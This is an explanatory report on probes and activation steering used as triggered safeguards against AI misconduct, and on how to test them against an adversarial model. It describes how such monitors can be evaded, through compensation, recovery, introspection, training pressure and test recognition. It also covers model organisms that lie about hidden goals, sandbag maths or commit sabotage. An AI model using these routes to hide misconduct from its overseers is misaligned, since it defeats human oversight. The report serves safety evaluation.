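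A feature that is a good detector can still fail to change what the model does when it is used as a control. One reason may be that later layers make little use of some features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Is there another route?

Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, 新智元 reports. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues.

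Naming the wrong author is harmless, but a model whose plan survived the steering might similarly switch to another action that fits the plan. No experiment here has shown this with plans, and the experiment about novelists is only weak evidence for it.

Alternative routes are also hard to find in advance. In a simple case, two components can each support the same action, with strengths f = 3 and g = 2, and only the stronger one counts:

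y = max(f, g)

Switching off g changes nothing, so a test on the intact model would make it look unimportant. Switching off f lowers y only from 3 to 2, and g then accounts for all of the remainder. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes this effect in real models: removing a primary circuit makes components that had seemed weak causally important. A developer who wants to know whether steering prevents a behaviour therefore has to look for other ways the model can produce it while the steering is on.

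### Hidden or removed?

Unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, is a good test of whether suppressing an answer removes the knowledge that produced it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge instead of removing it.

The researchers examined 23 models that had gone through unlearning, using WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when asked to pick A, B, C or D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

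According to 新智元, the knowledge was hidden in two main ways. Some models had learned a kind of switch that disrupts their computation when the input is about cybersecurity. This closely resembles a feature-triggered intervention, but training built it into the weights. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test seem to have relied on it. In other models, the right answer appeared partway through the layers but was displaced just before the output. Both are side effects of training and involve no deliberate concealment by the model.

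In some of these models, small internal changes brought suppressed answers back. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also reports that models can seem to forget information that can still be recovered. As with steering, hiding information may be enough against a malicious user, but it is much less reassuring when the model is the adversary.

Removing a capability seems possible when developers plan for it from the start. Anthropic trained a model so that its capabilities in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language each went into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as never training on that data, and it didn't degrade the model's general performance. But this method relies on sorting the training text by subject, and nobody knows how to sort it by whether it will give a model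 bad intentions.

### Compensation within the model

Interpretability researchers often ablate a component, or switch it off, to see what it does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as that Honus Wagner played baseball professionally. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a different prompt, then measured how much the score of the model's top answer fell.

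When researchers removed a layer, the score for the model's preferred answer fell much less than they expected. At middle layers, later parts of the model made up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer normally adds 2 to the score for "baseball", removing it would then lower the score by only 0.6. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's score, but lowered it less when it was already low.

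The name suggests a model that responds to injury by growing a new head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new happens at all. They varied the strength λ of an internal signal that helps a model judge whether a statement is true. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is reversed. The contribution E of a later component to the correct answer followed a straight line:

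E(λ) = own + γλ

With own = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the normal model, which counts against the correct answer. Once the signal is gone, it contributes 1, which supports the correct answer. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like compensation for the missing signal. The researchers call such a component a counterweight. Across four open models, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose components linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

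On this account, a model can compensate for steering without being aware of it, and a developer can partly predict the compensation. The size of γ correlated with how strongly the signal's output aligned with what a later component reads, as calculated from the weights alone (a rank correlation of 0.73). But the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range, and steering vectors often push activations well outside theirs.

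Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody intervenes. The cosine between the two layers' contributions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If both contributions are equally long and the cosine is −0.2, the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier one's contribution. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

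They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This would help explain why steering often requires such large vectors, such as those in Shih and colleagues' experiments, which were dozens of times longer than the natural difference. It also complicates detection, because a probe that reads one layer may fire on a feature that the model is about to remove. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so developers would have to check their own model.

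Steering can still work. The recovery in the Chinchilla model was partial, and steering more strongly or at several layers can outweigh it. But a developer who measures the effect of steering only at the layer where the rule acts will overestimate its effect on the answer.

### Recovery during a reply

A model can also recover from steering partway through its response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

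Recovery was rare. The larger model restarted in 7.4% of its replies and improved its answer in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials. They counted only explicit restarts, so a model that drifted back to the subject without one would not be counted. The researchers also could not tell whether the larger model did better because of its size, design or training.

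The restart may not mean that the model noticed the steering. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did in the comparison. The off-topic text itself apparently prompts much of the correction. The steered model's improvement after restarting is harder to explain, because it kept to the subject better than it did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length, with the same steering. They estimate that having recent on-topic text to continue from accounts for about half of the improvement.

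The researchers also found 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction. Switching these off lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so they play some part. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, and it then recovered in 14.8% of replies. A developer might well give an AI agent a similar instruction to keep it focused, and so make it more resistant to the developer's own safeguard.

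The steering in these tests made the answers worse, and the model's recovery was what a user would want. The researchers point out that a model cannot tell harmful steering from beneficial steering. Still, returning to a question about probability is very different from returning to a forbidden plan. A refusal is also a normal kind of reply, so a model steered into refusing may have less to correct than one steered into writing about body positions.

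### Can a model notice the intervention?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic told models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, then did so on only some trials. Models could sometimes tell which trials had an injection and name the concept. When the researchers injected the concept of "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought. The researchers caution that its description of the thought as overly intense may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged.

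These prompts give the model a lot of information about the intervention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that the researcher has access to its internals and will inject a thought about a specific word on half the trials. A deployed model gets no such warning. It is also far easier for a model to detect half of the interventions it has been told to expect than to spot an unannounced one among millions of ordinary requests.

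A probe that only reads activations doesn't change them, so a model has nothing to notice until the safeguard intervenes. Introspection is therefore more of a problem for steering, which changes activations, than for silent escalation to a second classifier. A model that noticed the steering would learn that something it had just done had set off a trigger.

### Accident, training and intent

A model could get past a trigger in three quite different ways, and they call for different remedies.

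First, the probe can miss misbehaviour by accident, either because its training data didn't include the relevant kind of case or because the model represents that case in an unfamiliar way. These gaps don't change in response to the detector, so testers who find one can collect examples and retrain the probe.

Training can also create gaps if the detector's score affects what the model learns. Suppose cheating on a task earns a model 10 points and honest work earns 8, and the developer deducts 5 whenever the detector fires. Detected cheating then earns 5, honest work 8 and undetected cheating 10. Training will favour honest work over detected cheating, but if the model tries a form of cheating that the detector misses, training will favour that most, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

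*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or evasive, depending on the set-up. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies, when the model learned from answers it hadn't just generated itself, and when a strong penalty kept it close to the original model. This is consistent with the fact that all three conditions make the model less likely to stumble on ways to cheat undetected. The detector responded mostly to whether an answer was true, but partly to incidental features of the text, which training could exploit.

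Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models misbehave, and a detector flags 90 of them and none of the others. If the developer discards those 90, the share of models that misbehave falls from 10% to about 1%, but the detector would catch none of the 10 misbehaving models that remain. A detector is therefore much less useful for checking models after it has been used to select them.

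Deliberate avoidance matters most for an adversarial model, but there is the least evidence about it. The model would have to suspect that a detector exists, have some control over the activations it reads, and keep that control while still doing what it set out to do. The results on introspection and resistance suggest that models have a little of the access this would take, in conditions that researchers arranged. Lindsey includes attempts to cover up disallowed actions among recent incidents involving Claude and other systems, but hiding an action from a reviewer is very different from altering one's own activations. Still, researchers have defeated activation-based detectors in laboratory settings, so developers can't assume that a capable model never could.

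### Three replies for the defender

A deployed model normally can't see the detector or its score, because the probe runs on the server and nothing about it enters the text the model reads. Without that feedback, it is hard for the model to learn to avoid the trigger. But when the rule acts, the refusal or interrupted task stays in the conversation, and an agent with a memory could compare cases to work out what triggers it. Developers also publish descriptions of their safeguards, and later models may train on them.

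The argument that a model can't see the probe fails if the model can access the system that runs it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models were given access to weights and had to repair a damaged copy of themselves. A model with 27 billion parameters succeeded, and smaller ones failed. The successful model clipped extreme values in the damaged part and in 19 other places it had flagged, rightly or wrongly, for the same problem, but it restored none of the damaged weights to their original values. The damaged rows were also more than 200 times their normal length, whereas a probe doesn't change the weights at all. The experiment involved no safeguard and no attempt at evasion, but it does mean that whether a model can see the probe depends on the permissions a company gives it. A coding agent that works on the company's own servers may have more of those permissions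 than a chatbot.

Developers can also keep detector scores out of the training reward, so that training doesn't directly favour activations that escape the probe. They give up only the improvement that training on the score might have brought. But the detector can still influence training indirectly. Suppose a probe flags a new model, the team changes the training data, and the next version raises no alarm. The team has now selected for a model that doesn't set off the probe, even though no reward included the score. A company can hold back one detector that nobody uses for such decisions, but it learns from that detector only by checking it, and each time it acts on the result, the detector becomes a little less independent of training.

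The defender can still reply that a model would have to get past several different detectors at once. If three detectors each catch 70% of cases and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. But their misses are not independent if 20% of cases contain nothing that any of the three can detect. Each detector can still catch 70% overall by catching 87.5% of the rest, but the three together miss about 20%, and a fourth of the same kind would hardly help.

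Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made usefully different mistakes, but they tested this on attacks by users, for which they had plenty of training data. Detectors for a model's own misconduct would probably all be trained on the same few model organisms, and could all miss misconduct that those organisms don't show. Combining detectors that read different things, such as activations, commands and file changes, should help more than combining several probes with different designs. Each added detector also brings false alarms. If any of three detectors can stop the model and each has a false positive rate of 0.05%, the combined rate can reach 0.15%, or 1,500 interruptions in a million harmless exchanges.

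## How should the system be tested against an adversary?

A useful test starts with a requirement that the system could fail to meet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, which adversaries they expect and what they assume. The guidance concerns malicious users, but the same approach works when the adversary is the model. For example, a developer could require the system to stop at least 80% of a coding agent's attempts to plant a flaw in the software it is writing, before anyone runs the code, and to interrupt at most one harmless task in 1,000.

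### Fixing the threshold first

The developer should settle the detector, the threshold, the action and the definition of a failure before the test begins. Training the detector, choosing the threshold and running the test each require a separate set of cases. If the developer chooses the threshold using the test cases, those cases can no longer be used to measure the false positive rate. With 1,000 harmless test cases, for example, the developer can always get a rate of 1% by setting the threshold so that only the ten highest scores set off the trigger, but the rate on new traffic could be very different.

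In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) measured how often their probes caught AI agents carrying out sabotage, using thresholds set on the test data. This is fair for comparing detectors, since they set every detector's threshold the same way, but it doesn't predict how a trigger would perform in use. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes more strictly, choosing the threshold on ordinary requests unrelated to coding and then measuring false alarms on coding requests.

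A small mistake in setting the threshold can greatly change how much a probe catches. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the deception probe from Apollo Research. They found that the released code calculated the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judged each text by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in one role-playing test, down from 96%.

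### From detection to prevention

The test should produce three rates: how often the trigger fires in time, how often the action then works, and how often the whole system prevents the harm. They are related by

P(stopped) = P(detected in time) × P(suppressed | detected in time)

where the vertical bar means "given that". With 95% detection and 90% suppression, the system stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. Out of 200 attempts, the trigger would miss 10, the action would fail in 19 of the remaining 190, and the system would stop 171. This breakdown also tells the developer what to improve. A perfect detector would raise the result only to 90%, whereas a perfect action would raise it to 95%.

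The suppression rate has to be measured on the cases that the trigger caught. If steering is instead tested separately, by switching it on for every case, multiplying its success rate by the trigger's detection rate gives the full system's success rate only if steering works equally well on the cases the trigger catches and the ones it misses. Suppose a detector catches 60% of cases, and steering works on 60% when it is always on. The product is 36%, but the true result could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the caught cases are ones where steering works. Running the complete system avoids this problem.

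The testers also need to run the same cases without the safeguard, because some attempts would fail anyway. If the model completes 160 of 200 attempts without the safeguard and 24 with it, the safeguard has prevented 85% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Crediting the safeguard with all 176 failures would give 88%. For an agent, the testers should follow each attempt to the end of the task, since steering may only delay the misconduct.

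### Holding out a whole source

Developers usually test a detector on a random subset of their examples, held out from training. These test examples are new to the detector, but they come from the same sources as its training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this overstates the performance of a detector of malicious prompts. The adversary in that study is a user, or an outsider who hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

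Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of four models. In the usual test, Fomin trained each probe on part of every dataset. In the stricter test, Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The table shows the AUROC in both tests.

| Model | Datasets shuffled together | Whole dataset held out |
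|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes look nearly perfect and equally good on the usual test, but the stricter test lowers their scores by about 8 to 17 points and shows large differences between them. Error rates at a fixed threshold change even more. On a dataset of harmless emails from the energy company Enron, the Llama probe's false positive rate was 0.8% when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none.

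A likely reason is that the probes partly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset is often enough to classify the prompt correctly. A separate classifier trained on the same Llama activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved the result by only 0.7 points.

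Fomin points out that this test measures how well a detector works on a new source, not against an attacker who adapts to it. The test can also be too easy if the datasets were built by similar methods. For detectors of a model's own misconduct, the corresponding test would leave one whole way of producing the misconduct out of the training data. For example, a developer could train the detector on models prompted to lie and test it on models that learned to lie through training.

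### Model organisms as tests

Cooney and colleagues ran such a test with 13 model organisms, which they trained from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. Some treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English and deny doing so. To check that the hidden belief was more than a memorised response, the researchers gave the organisms new tasks that depended on it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer model used the intended gender in 78% of such cases.

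The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. Two activation probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the model organisms. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

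Part of the problem was the threshold. On the model organisms, the Apollo probe's scores separated lies from honest responses better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy at the chosen threshold was only 0.52. If its false positive rate was still the intended 1%, it caught about 5% of the lies.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, got much better results on seven organisms from the same collection and one of their own. They used larger probes, trained on more than 150,000 examples of true and false statements. The probes had to separate an organism's false denials of its hidden goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. Their AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. However, a simpler measure did about as well on average, with a median AUROC of 0.91. This was how far the organism leaned towards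 "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful.

In another comparison, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe distinguished the lie from the true denial almost perfectly, which a monitor reading only the text could not have done. Because a probe could pass this test by detecting which organism was speaking rather than whether it was lying, comparisons within a single organism are stronger evidence.

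The probe did worst on an organism that underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers conclude that the organism may not have known about its goal until it saw the example, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. That is plausible, but it shows a weakness of these tests, because a failure could be due to either the detector or the organism. It is hard to tell which without already having a reliable way to read beliefs, as Smith and colleagues argued about labels in general. Cooney and colleagues add that testers can prove that a model holds a belief only if they can detect it somehow, so the best-hidden beliefs may never be tested.

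Hollinsworth and colleagues built their own model organism to recommend a fictional cloud company to business customers and to behave normally with users of a free version. The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials with business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials with free users. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users that in some sense has no hidden goal. A developer who tested only the free version would have seen almost no alarms, so a test has to cover the conditions in which a model is likely to misbehave.

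The closest tests to real agent work used SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. The best probe detected the sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower because they blocked many of the requests. The agents were instructed to pursue the second task, so the test doesn't show that probes would detect an aim the model had formed itself. In a second set of tasks, the researchers got the probe's score by asking whether the agent had worked towards "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. A real overseer wouldn't know precisely what to ask about.

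### Human testers and automated search

Skilled people find weaknesses that no prepared dataset contains. The test should measure how much work they need to get past the safeguard, so it needs a fixed time limit and a record of how the testers used their time. AISI found that the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, although its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

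If testers succeeded at a constant rate, 300 hours without a success would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 100 hours. In practice they learn as they go, so they could succeed more often in the next 300 hours. Hours of human work also measure how hard the system is for a malicious user to defeat, and are less informative about an adversarial model, which might run as thousands of copies.

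Automated search can make far more attempts than human testers, and a developer can repeat it after every change. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plain attack requests but 42.5% of the same requests after a language model had rewritten them. Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so the researchers also checked that the answers were still harmful. Scoring also needs care. One of their early searches got a high score by crashing the servers, because they had counted a missing answer as a success for the attacker.

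The result of a search for attacks depends on the number of attempts, so a report should give that number. The attacks it finds are valuable for training the next version of the detector, but once the developer has trained on them, they can no longer serve as new test cases.

### What the adversary knows

A detection rate means little unless the testers say what the adversary knew about the safeguard. The table lists four levels of knowledge, from the easiest test for the defender to the hardest.

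| What the adversary knows | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the safeguard | How well the system stops misconduct that makes no attempt to avoid it |
| A general description of the safeguard | How well it holds up against a model that has read what the developer published |
| When the trigger has fired | How well it holds up against an agent that can learn from interruptions |
| The detector itself, through training against it | How well it holds up under the strongest pressure the testers can apply |

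Cooney and colleagues did not train their model organisms to avoid the detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step. Testers with little computing power may still put less pressure on a model to avoid detection than training a leading model would, so even a good result at the last level might overstate how well the safeguard works.

Insiders' knowledge can also matter when testing the system around the detector. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), which the evaluation group METR published in October, describes an exercise that revealed gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents.

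The adversary also chooses when and how to misbehave. AISI warned in November 2026 that this choice, which testers call the attack policy, can make evaluations of monitors misleading. For example, if a trigger catches 99% of blatant sabotage and 50% of subtle sabotage, and nine in ten test cases are blatant, the measured detection rate is about 94%. But if a model attempts only subtle sabotage, the trigger would catch only 50% of its attempts. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of attempt, and give the worst result as well as the average.

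### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Cooney and colleagues suggest that it could instead misbehave in ways that are easy to catch during the test and save subtler misbehaviour for later. In that case, the measured detection rate would be too high, and adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

Testers can make the cases more realistic and check for unspoken signs that the model suspects a test, using the methods described earlier. Cooney and colleagues think the problem may be more manageable for detectors than for other safeguards, because testers can easily verify whether a model has avoided a detector. Testers can therefore reward an organism for avoiding the detector and penalise it for holding back. But Cooney and colleagues don't know whether this training would also change the beliefs the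 organism is supposed to have.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still pass all 1,000 trials about one time in twenty. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the bound rises to about 0.47%. To show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, the testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

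Repeated runs of similar tasks are seldom independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues' SHADE-Arena test had 700 runs but only 14 scenarios. If a safeguard stopped all 700 attempts and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.43%. If all 50 runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 14 independent trials, and the bound would be 19%. The correct bound would usually lie between these, so new scenarios are more informative than further runs of old ones.

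Tests that the model recognises weaken the bound in a similar way. If a model behaved well in 1,000 trials but recognised 800 of them as tests, only the other 200 would provide much evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Testers usually can't tell which trials the model recognised.

Even with independent trials, the bound applies only if future cases come from the same mixture as the test cases, but an adversary looks for cases in which the system fails. A thousand trials of one kind of sabotage without a failure give no numerical bound for another kind.

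### What to publish

A report on a triggered intervention should include at least:

- the false positive rate at the fixed threshold, for whole conversations or tasks and for each important group of users
- the detection, suppression and end-to-end rates, with the number of cases behind each one
- confidence intervals that take account of repeated scenarios
- the damage to ordinary tasks, both in normal use and with the action switched on for every task, because rare false alarms barely affect the average
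- what the adversary knew, and how many hours or attempts it had
- the date and model version of the last test

Confidence intervals can be wide even in a fairly large test. If the system stops 171 of 200 independent attempts, the 95% interval around 85.5% runs from about 80% to 90%. Measuring the false positive rate usually takes many more cases. In most tests with 1,000 harmless conversations, a trigger with a true false positive rate of 0.05% would give no false alarms, just like a perfect trigger. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 conversations without a false alarm.

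Outside parties should gather or assess the evidence, as AISI recommends. Developers can publish the rates while withholding details that would help an attacker.

AISI advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because new attacks appear. A triggered intervention also needs a new test after each model update, since retraining can change both the activations that the detector reads and how the model responds to steering. Results from one model don't reliably carry over to another. In Fomin's study, probes trained by the same method caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents when applied to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and none when applied to Qwen 3.5 2B's. An update to a single model would normally change the results much less, but the developer can't know how much without rerunning the test.
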